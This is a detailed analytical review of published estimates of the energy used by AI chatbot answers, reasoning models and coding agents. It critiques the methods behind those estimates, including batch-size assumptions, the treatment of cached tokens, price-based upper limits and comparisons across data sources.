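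R1 is the most relevant model for reasoning, and its comparison needed the most adjustment. The original measurement was 7.45 Wh per answer on B200s. Oviedo and colleagues multiplied this by 2.8 to estimate energy use on H100s, because the B200 generates tokens 2.8 times as fast. But the B200 also draws more power, so the energy difference is smaller than the speed difference. Chung and colleagues compared the two chips and found a median energy saving of 35%, which implies a factor of about 1.5, or 11.5 Wh per answer. The measured answers averaged 11,287 tokens, more than twice the length of the simulated ones.

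These problems happen to offset each other. With the smaller conversion factor, and multipliers of 1.7 for the rest of the server and 1.2 for the building, the measurement for R1 comes to about 7.5 joules per token, compared with 7.6 in the simulation. But the same conversion gives only 4.2 joules for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture, so the close match for R1 doesn't justify much confidence.

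### Were public estimates 4 to 20 times too high?

The study's most quoted claim is that public estimates based on unrealistic serving conditions overstated energy use by 4 to 20 times. The range comes from a few comparisons, all for ordinary answers. The smallest gap is for R1, where the International Energy Agency (IEA) had estimated 2.25 Wh and the simulation gives 0.63 Wh. De Vries's estimate of 2.9 Wh is about nine times the median for the large models. AI Energy Score's result for Llama 3.1 70B, converted to FP8, is 11 times the simulated one. The largest gap is for Mixtral 8x22B, where the IEA's estimate of 1.25 Wh is 21 times the simulated 0.06 Wh.

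The claim is convincing for estimates that assume a large service normally handles one request at a time, although AI Energy Score tests that way to compare models, not to predict a company's electricity use. The claim is less convincing for de Vries's figure. The study lists it as assuming no batching or serving engine, but Patel and Ahmad assumed twice the chip utilisation of FasterTransformer, Nvidia's serving software at the time. The figure was too high mainly because of the 2,000-token responses. Some of the remaining gap reflects real progress in chips and models since early 2023.

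The study identifies no public estimate for reasoning answers that was too high, so this claim does not justify dividing a figure for a long answer by 4 or 20.

### Long answers and long contexts

Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation probably underestimates the energy used for very long answers. Its benchmarks stop at about 4,000 output tokens, and it assumes that throughput stays constant beyond that, although throughput falls as the KV cache grows.

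In their supplement, throughput fell by 36% for Llama 3.1 405B, 28% for Llama 3.1 70B and 27% for Mixtral when output length rose from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. A 36% drop would raise the hand-calculated energy for a 10,000-token answer from 6.5 to 10.2 Wh, and throughput would presumably fall further at that length.

Energy per token calculated from the simulated medians instead falls from 3.7 joules for ordinary answers to 2.8 joules for long ones. A longer answer spreads the energy used to process the prompt over more tokens, but later tokens use more energy than earlier ones, as Niu and colleagues confirmed by measurement.

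The assumption about power also matters more for long answers. In the main simulation, server power doesn't depend on throughput. When Oviedo and colleagues let the two rise together, the median increased by 3% for ordinary answers and 20% for long ones.

The main formula counts only output tokens, so it underestimates energy use for long inputs. By Epoch AI's method, a 500-token answer uses about 2.5 Wh with a 10,000-token input and 40 Wh with a 100,000-token input. Both figures assume that the model processes the whole input from scratch and that computation grows with the square of the input's length.

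Agents usually reuse most of their context from a cache, and estimation methods count these cached tokens very differently. Vartziotis and colleagues applied several methods to a typical request from their coding-agent records, with 153,355 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. EcoLogits, a widely used estimator that ignores input, gave 0.71 Wh. Their own method, which includes the energy needed to read the cache, gave 11.5 Wh, and treating the cached tokens as new input gave 30.1 Wh.

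Over the ten weeks of work, EcoLogits estimated about 10 kWh and the paper's method about 250 kWh. Cached context accounts for a factor of 6.7 in that 25-fold difference, and the rest comes mostly from how the two methods model the GPU. Nobody has checked either method against metered energy for contexts this long.

### Older models and an interested party

Oviedo and colleagues consider 200 billion parameters or more a reasonable size for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the developers have since replaced both models, and the sizes of their replacements are unknown. The estimate for a current frontier model uses three older open-weight models as stand-ins, so it could be too high or too low.

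The hardware assumption is more likely to make the estimate too high. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses a newer open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 or GB300 chips. According to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), such a rack decodes 7,583 tokens per second per GPU with DeepSeek's model, 2.7 times as many as H100s. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* reports up to a 55-fold difference when each user gets 75 tokens per second. The newer chips also draw more power, so energy per token falls by less than these ratios suggest.

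The simulation's eight authors all work for Microsoft, which sells AI services and benefits if people believe those services use little energy. They disclose their employment, and anyone can repeat the calculation with other numbers because it relies on public benchmarks and a simple formula. Their simplifications don't consistently favour the company. Assuming constant throughput lowers the estimate for long answers, but using a slow benchmark for R1 raises it.

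## Can a model's speed or price reveal its energy use?

A model's speed and price give clues to its energy use, but they aren't enough to calculate it. An outsider estimating energy from speed has to assume how many other requests share the machine. Dividing the price by the cost of electricity gives a loose upper limit. For the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, that limit is almost 70 times the energy calculated from server speeds.

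### From response time to watt-hours

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy use of 30 models, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using public records of how fast each one responds. Their formula is

$$\text{energy} = \left(\text{delay} + \frac{\text{output tokens}}{\text{tokens per second}}\right) \times \text{power per request} \times \text{PUE}$$

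The delay (the wait before the first token appears) and the speed come from tests of the commercial services. To get the power per request, Jegham and colleagues sorted the models into five hardware classes by size, from one GPU for the smallest to eight for the largest. When a developer hadn't published a model's size, they classified the model by its name and performance. They put GPT-4o in the largest class and GPT-4o mini one class below, on four GPUs.

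The calculation for a 1,000-token answer from GPT-4o works out roughly like this:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Eight H100s or H200s | 10.2 kW at full power |
| Power in use | GPUs and the rest of the server each draw about half their maximum | 5.2 kW |
| Share per request | Eight requests run at once | 650 W |
| Building | PUE of 1.12 | 730 W |
| Time | About 6 seconds | 1.2 Wh |

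The six seconds in the last row is calculated from the published result of 1.2 Wh. Only the time comes from observing the service. The batch size of eight is inferred indirectly from the fact that most models start to answer within a second, a delay that earlier studies had found with batches of 4 to 16. If GPT-4o's servers handled 64 requests at once at the same speed and power, the answer would use 0.15 Wh. The figures leave out idle machines, including any unused GPUs in the same server.

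These were the results for three OpenAI models and DeepSeek-R1, as the companies served them in spring 2025:

| Model | 100 tokens in, 300 out | 1,000 in, 1,000 out | 10,000 in, 1,500 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | 1.2 Wh | 1.8 Wh |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 Wh | 1.4 Wh | 2.1 Wh |
| o3 | 7.0 Wh | 21 Wh | 39 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 Wh | 29 Wh | 34 Wh |

The o3 figures are especially uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 Wh on the longest prompt. The companies have since replaced all four models, so the values are mainly of historical interest.

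The method's one advantage for reasoning models is that it captures hidden reasoning, which takes time even when outsiders cannot count the tokens. R1's figure rises by only 5 Wh when the visible answer grows from 300 to 1,000 tokens. At that rate, the 300 visible tokens account for about 2 of the 24 Wh, and the rest comes from the delay before them, when the model was presumably reasoning. But the formula also counts time spent in a queue, at the same power as time spent computing. Variable delays may explain why the estimate for o3-mini at high reasoning effort is lower for the longest prompt (4.6 Wh) than for the medium one (5.1 Wh).

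The formula assigns the same power to every OpenAI model in the largest class on the same hardware, so ranking those models by energy is the same as ranking them by response time. GPT-4.5 didn't use extended reasoning, yet its estimated energy use for the longest prompt is 30 Wh. Jegham and colleagues suggest that its architecture is inefficient, which may be true, but the estimate would be just as high if the model were slow because many customers shared its chips.

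### Why the smaller model seemed to use more

The energy estimate for GPT-4o mini depends on how its slow responses are explained. It generated 60% fewer tokens per second than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service, but only 27% fewer on Microsoft's Azure. Jegham and colleagues reasoned that a smaller model should be at least as fast as a bigger one on the same chips, so they concluded that OpenAI ran GPT-4o mini on older A100s and Microsoft ran it on H100s. With that assumption, they estimated that GPT-4o mini used as much energy as GPT-4o on short prompts and about 18% more on long ones, a difference they attributed to the older chips.

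Their own power figures suggest instead that GPT-4o mini's estimate is higher because it took about 2.4 times as long as GPT-4o and was assigned about half the power. The switch to A100s slightly lowers the estimate, since by their assumptions a request draws about 350 watts with cooling on four A100s and about 400 on four H100s.

The assumed chip would explain the slow speed, but so could a larger batch. Suppose that OpenAI ran GPT-4o mini on H100s and served 32 requests at once, which slowed each of them down. If the GPUs drew the same total power, each request would account for about 100 watts, and the 1,000-token answer would use 0.4 Wh, a third of GPT-4o's figure. The customer would see the same speed. According to *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the research, methods based on batching lower energy use but increase delays. Routing and caching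 often reduce both.

Jegham and colleagues supported their conclusion with a statistical test, which found significant differences between the two companies' services on longer answers. But the test compared energy values they had calculated from the speeds and assumed chips. It is good evidence that the speeds differed, but it can't distinguish an older chip from one handling more requests at once.

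### Testing time against measured energy

In March 2026, Krupp and colleagues tested whether running time could be used to estimate energy use. They ran two small open-weight Mistral models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, on six types of Nvidia GPU. They sent each model the same 100 prompts in batches of eight, repeated the run ten times and recorded the energy with monitoring software. In the results below for the smaller model, "PCI" marks the lower-power, plug-in version of a card.

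| GPU | Time per token | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| A100-PCI | 8.8 ms | 3.4 J |
| A100, 40 GB | 8.5 ms | 3.8 J |
| A100, 80 GB | 8.1 ms | 4.0 J |
| H100-PCI | 5.6 ms | 3.3 J |
| H100 | 5.1 ms | 3.9 J |
| H200 | 4.8 ms | 3.7 J |

Time per token was a poor guide to which card used less energy. The slowest card took 85% longer per token than the fastest but used 9% less energy, because it drew much less power. But energy per token varied by only about 20% between cards for this model and about 30% for the larger one, so someone who knew the model and the batch size could guess the wrong card and still estimate energy use fairly well.

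Krupp and colleagues also estimated each run's energy without a meter, as an outsider could, by multiplying its time by 90% of the card's rated power. The estimates were 16 to 43% below the recorded energy. They attribute the gap to parts of the card that the rating leaves out, such as power conversion. However, the recorded energy implies that the H100-PCI, which is rated at 400 watts, drew 585 watts on average. A card can't exceed its limit by that much for half an hour, so the software's total probably includes other parts of the computer or an allowance for cooling. Some of the gap would then come from what the software counted, not from using time as a proxy.

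They then timed the same two models on Mistral's commercial service. The 12-billion-parameter model took about as long per token as it had on the newer cards, and the 7-billion-parameter model took slightly longer than it had. They used these times only to choose the H100-PCI as the likely equivalent of the service's hardware. They then multiplied the number of tokens by that card's energy per token, and estimated that the run on the paid service used 100 Wh for the smaller model and 204 Wh for the larger one.

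The match is also weaker than it looks, because a server that handled more customers per GPU, or spread the model over several GPUs, could deliver the same speed with very different energy use per token. Nobody compared the estimates with Mistral's electricity use. Krupp and colleagues list multi-GPU use as a limitation but still conclude that time per token is a "reasonable proxy". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that, if the weights are public, an outsider can measure a plausible energy figure on their own hardware and use timing to check that the hardware isn't obviously wrong.

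A follow-up study with more local set-ups had the same problem. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, tested a newer Mistral model with 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. They measured its time and energy use on inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens in 15 set-ups, which combined three groups of GPUs with batch sizes from 1 to 16. Then they timed Mistral's service on the same inputs and looked for the set-up whose times were closest.

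The best match was two H200s handling one request at a time. A commercial service is unlikely to work that way, because batching requests is the main way to keep costs down. The match also wasn't very close, since for short inputs the service took about 70% longer than the two H200s for each additional output token. The paper acknowledges that different hardware, power draw or serving arrangements can produce similar times, and presents its energy figures as estimates based on the local set-up's power draw.

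Its results on input length are more solid, because they come from direct measurement of GPU energy. For the two H200s, the fitted formula gives 0.8 Wh for a 1,000-token answer to a 10,000-token input, and 2.8 Wh if the input is 100,000 tokens long. (Each prompt began with random text to stop the server from reusing earlier work, so an agent with a well-filled cache would use less.)

Even with full access to the machines, time can be a misleading guide to energy use unless power is also known. In *EnergyLens*, Palladino, Palermo and colleagues (2026) divided models over several GPUs in different ways and found that the fastest arrangement and the one with the lowest energy use differed in over 20% of the configurations they tested. They also checked how often an existing formula for predicting delay could identify which of two arrangements used less energy. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral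 model, it ranked 96% of pairs correctly when they multiplied the predicted delay by the power measured for each arrangement. It ranked only 67% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, when they used one average power for all arrangements, a figure that customers of a proprietary service don't have.

### Rated power and Token Arena

Token Arena, the comparison of commercial services by Gao and colleagues, also calculates energy from speed, but starts from the rated power of the chip:

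$$\text{energy per token} = \frac{\text{rated power} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{PUE}}{\text{tokens per second}}$$

The rated power comes from the manufacturer's specifications. Michigan Engineering (2026) warns that multiplying a GPU's maximum power by the number of GPUs gives only the highest possible energy use. Token Arena allows for this by assuming 70% utilisation, but the formula leaves out the energy used by the rest of the server.

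The larger problem is the speed in the formula. Gao and colleagues measured it with a single stream of text, so it is the speed one customer gets, while the rated power belongs to the whole chip. Their worked example is gpt-oss-120b on a chip from the company Cerebras, which takes up an entire silicon wafer and has a rated power of 23 kW:

$$\frac{23{,}000 \times 0.7 \times 1.2}{2{,}988} \approx 6.5\ \text{J per token}$$

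To account for other customers on the same chip, the paper reduces this to 0.18 joules per token, as if 36 streams shared the chip. It doesn't explain that number. At 2,900 tokens per solution and 78% accuracy, this comes to about 670 joules per correct answer. But the paper's main results list 6.2 joules for this service, including what it calls a "batch-size adjustment". The 0.18 joules already allowed for sharing, so the calculation seems to apply a similar correction twice, and the second one lowers the result by a factor of about 108.

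This probably explains why Token Arena's absolute values are so far below measured ones. Gao and colleagues state that they modelled the energy and would find direct measurement more credible. They argue that the sixfold difference they report between services is too large to come from errors in the energy assumptions. But a hundredfold adjustment could easily produce a sixfold difference if it varied between services.

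### Matching closed models to open ones

A more ambitious project, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), measures open-weight models in many set-ups and uses them as stand-ins for proprietary ones. The Sustainable AI Group, which Heatmap News describes as a research and advisory company, launched it in September 2026. The group's chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, also worked on AI Energy Score.

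The group first tested more than 20 open-weight models with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. In over 2,400 runs, it varied the hardware, the batch size and the way the models were split across several chips. It then matched each proprietary model to the open-weight models with the closest observed performance, and used their measured power curves to estimate the proprietary model's energy use. Finally, it calibrated the estimates against the few figures developers have disclosed.

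CLEER improves on the earlier methods because its power figures come from measurements under a wide range of conditions. An outsider no longer has to assume that a GPU draws half its maximum power or that every server handles eight requests. But the matching still relies on performance that customers can observe, so it can pick the wrong stand-in even if the power measurements are accurate.

This approach doesn't work for Gemini, because Google runs its models on its own chips, called TPUs, and outsiders have no tool for measuring their energy use directly. The group instead starts from Google's disclosed figure for the energy its AI chips use on a median prompt. It adjusts that figure using Gemini's observed performance, the published power characteristics of TPUs and assumptions about how Google deploys them. It then estimates the range of uncertainty by running a simulation with many random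 draws. The Gemini estimates therefore depend on a figure from May 2025, which covers a mix of models that Google has since updated.

Calibration makes good use of scarce data, but it leaves no independent data for checking the method. If a CLEER estimate for an ordinary chat answer is close to Google's or OpenAI's disclosed figure, the match is no longer independent evidence that the method works.

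The group reports several main findings:

| Comparison | Difference in estimated energy |
|---|---|
| Choice of model for the same task | More than 30-fold |
| High-capability versions (Opus, Pro, Sol) against light ones (Haiku, Flash, Terra) | Nearly 4-fold on average |
| Typical agentic session against typical chat session, same model | 27-fold |
| Heavy agentic session against typical chat session, same model | More than 100-fold |

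The agentic multiples are probably the most reliable of these. They compare a model with itself, so an error in the model's estimated energy per token mostly cancels out. The multiples then depend mainly on token counts, which the group took from public records of conversations and coding-agent sessions. Other agents may use more or fewer tokens than the agents in those records.

Comparisons between models lack this protection because each model's error is separate. They also leave out differences in reasoning length, because Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assigns every model the same number of tokens for a given session. The results therefore mainly reflect energy per token. If one model reasons for 20,000 tokens where another needs 5,000, it would use four times as much energy at the same energy per token, but the dashboard would show them as equal. The fourfold difference between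 high-capability and light versions also does not account for the share of problems each one solves.

CLEER found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its estimated energy use. Yang and Armour also found no clear trend in their measurements of open-weight models.

The dashboard counts energy used by the whole server, idle capacity and the building, which is more than most outside estimates cover. Its default PUE is 1.45, an average for American data centres. Microsoft's is about 1.12 according to Jegham and colleagues, so the default would raise the estimate for a model on Azure by almost 30%. Users can change the PUE, and it doesn't affect the ranking of models if all of them have the same value.

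The Sustainable AI Group has a commercial interest in the subject. It offers companies model-specific energy factors for their carbon accounts and is preparing a data feed for accounting software. It developed CLEER with companies that needed such numbers, including the online marketplace Etsy. These services are worth more when developers publish nothing, and a customer might prefer a precise-looking number to a wide range. However, the group has published a technical report and data, and says it will replace its estimates with trustworthy figures from developers as soon as they exist.

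### Price as an upper limit

Anyone can look up what a proprietary model costs. If the developer doesn't charge less than it pays for electricity, the price of an answer limits the energy it can have used:

$$\text{energy per answer} \leq \frac{\text{price per answer}}{\text{electricity tariff}}$$

The limit covers all the electricity the provider pays for, including what idle machines and cooling use. It also needs no assumptions about the model or the chips. Its weakness is that electricity is only a small part of the price.

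Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because its energy use can also be calculated from published server speeds. When Epoch AI compared prices, companies charged an average of $3.50 per million tokens for it, so a 10,000-token answer cost 3.5 cents. At an assumed tariff of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 440 Wh, which sets an upper limit on the answer's energy use. At 4 cents, which a very large customer might get in some places, the limit would be 875 Wh. The Microsoft formula, with the faster of the two published speeds, gives 6.5 Wh.

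Assuming a cost for the chips gives a tighter limit. At $2 an hour, the H100 rental price that Epoch AI used, 3.5 cents pays for 63 seconds of one GPU. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,050 watts per GPU, which includes the server and building, the answer used at most 18 Wh, less than three times the calculated value. But a company that owns its chips may pay much less than $2 an hour for them, so the same price could cover more chip time and more energy. The limit also fails if the company sells the model at a loss to win customers.

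The looser limit still holds under most subsidies. In this example, electricity costs about 8 cents per GPU-hour, or 4% of the rental price, so a company could charge half of what its chips cost and still take in many times its electricity bill. Neither limit works for a free chatbot, and a flat monthly subscription has no price per answer.

Using price to compare two models is a different matter. Prices do tend to rise with energy use, because a larger model or a longer answer takes up more chip time, and chip time costs both money and electricity. But many other things affect the price:

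- **Profit margins** vary. If two models cost customers the same, and one developer keeps 80% of the price while the other keeps 20%, the second spends four times as much on providing the answer.
- **Hardware costs** can move in the opposite direction from energy. Older chips are usually cheaper to rent than new ones but use more electricity per token, so the cheaper service may be the less efficient one.
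- **Discounts** change the price without necessarily changing the computation. Providers typically take 50% off for work that can wait, according to Gao and colleagues. Waiting may allow larger batches, but nothing guarantees that it halves the energy.

In Token Arena's price data, the 19 services running gpt-oss-120b charged between $0.20 and $0.65 per million tokens, counting three input tokens for every output token. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the lowest and highest prices would give energy limits of 2.5 and 8.1 Wh per thousand tokens for the same model.

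In about four out of five of CLEER's comparisons between pairs of models, the cheaper model also had the lower estimated energy use. Token counts predicted the order about as often for the open-weight models that Yang and Armour measured. CLEER's result is less solid than theirs because CLEER estimated energy use, largely from observed performance, rather than metering it. If some of those estimates are wrong, price could be a better or worse guide than this suggests.

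## How closely do the estimates for proprietary models agree?

The better estimates for an ordinary chatbot answer agree to within a factor of two. Those for a reasoning answer span a factor of 30, and nearly all of them come from one study. For coding agents, two methods applied to the same usage log gave totals that differed by a factor of 25.

The broadest comparison is Bahi's TokWatt database, whose 134 estimates come from 13 sources.

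### Putting the estimates on one boundary

Bahi converts every estimate to the same boundary, which covers the server and the building but not idle machines or manufacture. If an estimate counts only the chips, he multiplies it by 1.72, which is Google's full energy per prompt divided by the chips' part of it. If it covers the server but not the building, he multiplies it by 1.13, the median PUE in his sources. De Vries's figure of 2.9 Wh left out cooling, for example, so it becomes

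$$2.9\ \text{Wh} \times 1.13 \approx 3.3\ \text{Wh}$$

Only 22 of the 132 estimates with an energy value needed either factor, so the exact factors matter little. When Bahi raised the factor of 1.72 to 2, his values for chat, reasoning and agents didn't change. A factor of 2 or more may suit some sites better, since Ostrovsky writes that chips use less than half of the power in an AI data centre.

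Bahi also tried the conversion on Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the chips in the company's most efficient data centres. It came to 0.17 Wh, well short of the full 0.24. He explains that the narrow figure comes from unusually busy machines, and that the factor can't correct for this. But the test couldn't have shown whether 1.72 is right, because the factor comes from the same Google data and cancels out:

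$$\frac{0.10 \times (0.24 / 0.14)}{0.24} = \frac{0.10}{0.14} \approx 0.7$$

The 0.14 Wh figure is the chips' energy use per prompt across all of Google's data centres, so the shortfall is just the difference between Google's best sites and its average ones.

### Five estimates for a chat answer

The database has 33 estimates for a short chat answer, from 0.032 Wh for a model with 8 billion parameters to de Vries's 3.3. Most of that hundredfold spread disappears when Bahi keeps only estimates for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large service. The five that remain differ by a factor of 1.8:

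| Estimate | Energy | How obtained | Output tokens | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 Wh | Measured, median prompt | Not published | |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.30 Wh | Calculated from operations | 500 | 2.1 J |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | Simulated from server speeds | 300 | 3.7 J |
| Altman | 0.34 Wh | Disclosed without a method | Not published | |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | Calculated from response time | 300 | 5.0 J |

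Epoch AI's estimate is the best evidence that the agreement is real. It appeared in February 2025, months before either company published a figure, so nobody could have adjusted it to match theirs. The three calculations also start from different data.

However, all three estimates assume a server with eight H100-generation GPUs that draws between 50% and 70% of its maximum power. If OpenAI used different hardware, all three would probably be wrong in the same direction. Oviedo and colleagues also published after the two companies had disclosed their figures, and cite the closeness of their own estimates to those figures as support.

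The five figures also describe slightly different things. Google's is a median and Altman's is an average. The simulation by Oviedo and colleagues has a median of 0.31 Wh but a mean of 0.56 Wh, so it looks less close to Altman's figure if one compares their averages.

The three calculated figures also differ more per token (by a factor of 2.4) than per answer (by a factor of 1.4). Epoch AI's energy per token is lower, but it assumed a longer answer than the other two, which narrows the gap per answer. For a 10,000-token reasoning answer, the same per-token values would give about 6, 10 and 14 Wh.

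Bahi's choice of models also narrows the range. Adding the other two estimates in his reference set for chat, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, widens the spread to fourfold. The median of all seven is 0.34 Wh, the same as Altman's number, which is the only one of the five with no stated boundary. A few tenths of a watt-hour is still a well-supported figure for a default chatbot answer in 2025, but the second decimal place means very little.

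### Epoch AI's 0.6 watt-hours

According to Ostrovsky's guide, which Epoch AI published in July 2026, a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message. This looks twice as high as Epoch AI's old figure, but unlike the five estimates above, it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

The guide doesn't give the split between generating the response and developing the model, but it estimates that the response takes roughly 100 trillion calculations, the same number as in the 2025 estimate. If those calculations still use about 0.3 Wh, development would account for the other half of the 0.6 Wh. Development includes more than the final training run, which made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of the three developers charted in Ostrovsky's guide. The 0.6 Wh figure is therefore not evidence that chatbot answers now use more energy,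 and it isn't comparable with Google's 0.24 Wh or Altman's 0.34 Wh.

### Reasoning answers rest on one study

Bahi's median estimate for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind that median come from Jegham and colleagues, who assumed batches of eight. If that batch size is too small, all nine estimates are too high, and so is the median.

The tenth estimate, from Oviedo and colleagues, is 3.9 Wh for a 5,000-token output. The other nine are for 1,000 visible tokens plus an unknown amount of hidden reasoning. The two methods could give similar totals for quite different amounts of work, so the tenth estimate may not independently support the others.

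A 30-fold range isn't necessarily a sign of error. Yang and Armour measured a 33-fold range in energy per correct answer among strong open-weight models on competition mathematics, so reasoning models may really differ this much. To separate real differences from errors, one needs several estimates for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 has them:

| Basis of the R1 figure | Energy per answer |
|---|---|
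| DeepSeek's serving methods on 96 H100s, 10,000 tokens | 1.6 Wh |
| Measured on B200s, GPUs only, 11,287 tokens on average | 7.5 Wh |
| Simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, about 5,000 tokens | 10.6 Wh |
| Slower published server speed, 10,000 tokens | 23 Wh |
| Response time of DeepSeek's service, 1,000 visible tokens | 29 Wh |

The highest energy estimate is 18 times the lowest, even for a model whose size and design are public. Most of that gap must come from differences in how each source ran the model or assumed it was run, and some from differences in answer length. Estimates for proprietary models have an additional source of uncertainty because the models' sizes are unknown.

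### One delegated job

The figures for coding agents come from individual users' logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the token count of every model call to the user's computer, so the user has to guess only the energy per token.

Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, derived that energy from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a 100,000-token input with about 530 tokens of output. He assumed that an output token uses five times as much energy as an input token, because Anthropic charges five times as much for it:

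$$\text{energy per input token} = \frac{40\ \text{Wh}}{100{,}000 + 5 \times 530} \approx 390\ \text{Wh per million}$$

Output tokens then use 1,950 Wh per million, and cached tokens, which cost a tenth as much as fresh input, use 39 Wh per million. With these values, Couch's median session used 41 Wh and his median day 1,300 Wh. He calls this "napkin math". Using Epoch AI's 10,000-token example would have halved all these results.

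The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did a similar calculation in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink in August 2026. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which set off more than 14,000 model calls and processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. Bahi's value for one delegated job comes only from this source.

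| | Couch | Hausfather |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a median session | 592,000 | About 10 million |
| Energy per session | 41 Wh | About 600 Wh |
| Energy per million tokens | 69 Wh | 60 Wh |

Couch's and Hausfather's sessions differ 15-fold in energy, almost entirely because Hausfather's were longer. Their results per token are close, but this is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Hausfather converted his tokens to energy using three published sets of factors, one of which was Couch's, and both took the same 10% figure for cached text from the same price list.

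Couch also made a check using Anthropic's revenue, which was roughly $10 billion a year at the time. At about 75 Wh per dollar of usage, that revenue would imply 85 megawatts for answering requests. Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's estimate, had put the company's figure above 80 megawatts. The match is encouraging, but he supplied both the figure used for the check and the original estimate, and the figure used for the check is a minimum.

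Direct measurements support the general direction of the estimates, but not their size. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured the energy use of agents doing software tasks on three kinds of hardware and found that it generally rose as the agent set-up became more complex. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) analysed eight frontier models on a standard set of programming problems and found that agents use far more tokens than single-turn reasoning about code, mostly because of input tokens.

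Token counts taken from logs can also be wrong. Hausfather's log repeated each response's usage several times, so a simple sum would have overcounted the tokens by a factor of 2.2. Vartziotis and colleagues found that their engineer's Claude Code logs undercounted tokens, because they recorded only the last call of each job that the agent passed to a helper. The helpers' true token count was ten times higher, but correcting it raised the total energy by only about 5%.

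### What does re-reading cost?

About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were cached text that the model read again at each step. No provider discloses how much energy this takes, so he varied it from 1% to 25% of the energy for fresh input. Couch's factors show how much depends on that choice. Take an average prompt from Hausfather's log, with 2.9 million tokens, and treat everything other than cache reads and output as new text written to the cache, for which Couch's value is 490 Wh per million:

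| Energy of a cached token, relative to fresh input | Cache reads | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 Wh | 74 Wh | 85 Wh |
| 10% | 109 Wh | 74 Wh | 182 Wh |
| 25% | 271 Wh | 74 Wh | 345 Wh |

One unknown moves the total by a factor of four, nearly the whole width of Hausfather's range.

Price is also a crude guide to the energy used by cached tokens. The customer pays the same for 150,000 cached tokens whether the model then writes ten tokens or a thousand, but the energy rises with the output because the model rereads the whole cache for every token it writes. Vartziotis and colleagues include these repeated reads, and calculate that cached text in a typical request from their log used about 28% as much GPU energy as it would have as fresh input, slightly more than Hausfather's upper limit.

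Their log covers 752 tasks. Dividing their totals by that number shows how far the answer depends on the treatment of cached text:

| Method | Ten-week total | Per task |
|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits, output only | 9.9 kWh | 13 Wh |
| Their model, cached text free | 36.8 kWh | 49 Wh |
| Their model, cached text read from memory | 248 kWh | 330 Wh |
| Their model, cached text processed afresh | 456 kWh | 606 Wh |

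Hausfather's 150 Wh falls between the second and third rows. The third row describes what the chips do most realistically, but its value is probably too high. Vartziotis and colleagues place that value at or towards the high end of the plausible range. Their low-end total falls by a factor of 3.2 if the memory energy of an H100 replaces their fitted value. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* supports the basic point with a separate formula, fitted to measurements of smaller models. It estimates that, without caching, an agent's request uses 13 times as much energy as a chat request, and 4.8 times as much with caching.

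Errors can also pass from one estimate to the next. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), which proposes scheduling agents' work for times of cleaner electricity, starts from another study's figure of 33.8 Wh for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. It divides that energy between input and output tokens according to their prices, and assigns each cached token 10% of the energy of an input token. Part of the 33.8 Wh presumably went into hidden reasoning, so this method attributes some of the reasoning energy to input tokens. With Couch's five-to-one ratio of output to input, a million cached tokens would use about 190 Wh, five times his own estimate.

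Users have some control over this part of the total. In the Vartziotis log, the average call read 70,000 cached tokens early in a session and 372,000 near the end, because each new task included the text of earlier ones. Starting every task in a fresh session would have cut the estimate from 248 to 97 kWh. The true saving would be smaller, because the agent would sometimes have to look up information from earlier tasks again.

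### Falling per token, rising per task

Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold within a year, but neither the Sustainable AI Group's CLEER estimates nor Yang and Armour's measurements show a clear trend in energy use with model release date.

These results are compatible because they compare different things. Google tracked one product while changing its models, the hardware and the way it ran the models. Yang and Armour tested old and new models on the same machines, which excludes any gain from better chips. The Sustainable AI Group's dashboard also assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so it doesn't capture the extra energy used by longer answers. An old model may use much less energy today than at its release, while a new, larger model uses as much per token as the old one did then. Ostrovsky describes this pattern across the industry: a given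 level of ability takes less energy each year, but developers more than offset the savings by building bigger models.

AI Energy Score's leaderboard is similarly mixed. For a model of the same size, energy use without reasoning changed little during 2025, but it was far higher with reasoning on. AI World's *How output length shapes AI's energy footprint* (2025) points to the number of tokens reasoning models generate per answer.

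Requests have also grown longer. The SIMPLE paper gives median prompts of 750 to 1,050 tokens for earlier workloads and 68,000 for agents, while median outputs rose from about 80–105 tokens to 247. Part of that growth comes from a change in the kind of work, since few people gave chatbots prompts as long as those agents use. Outputs are still short because an agent splits a job across many calls.

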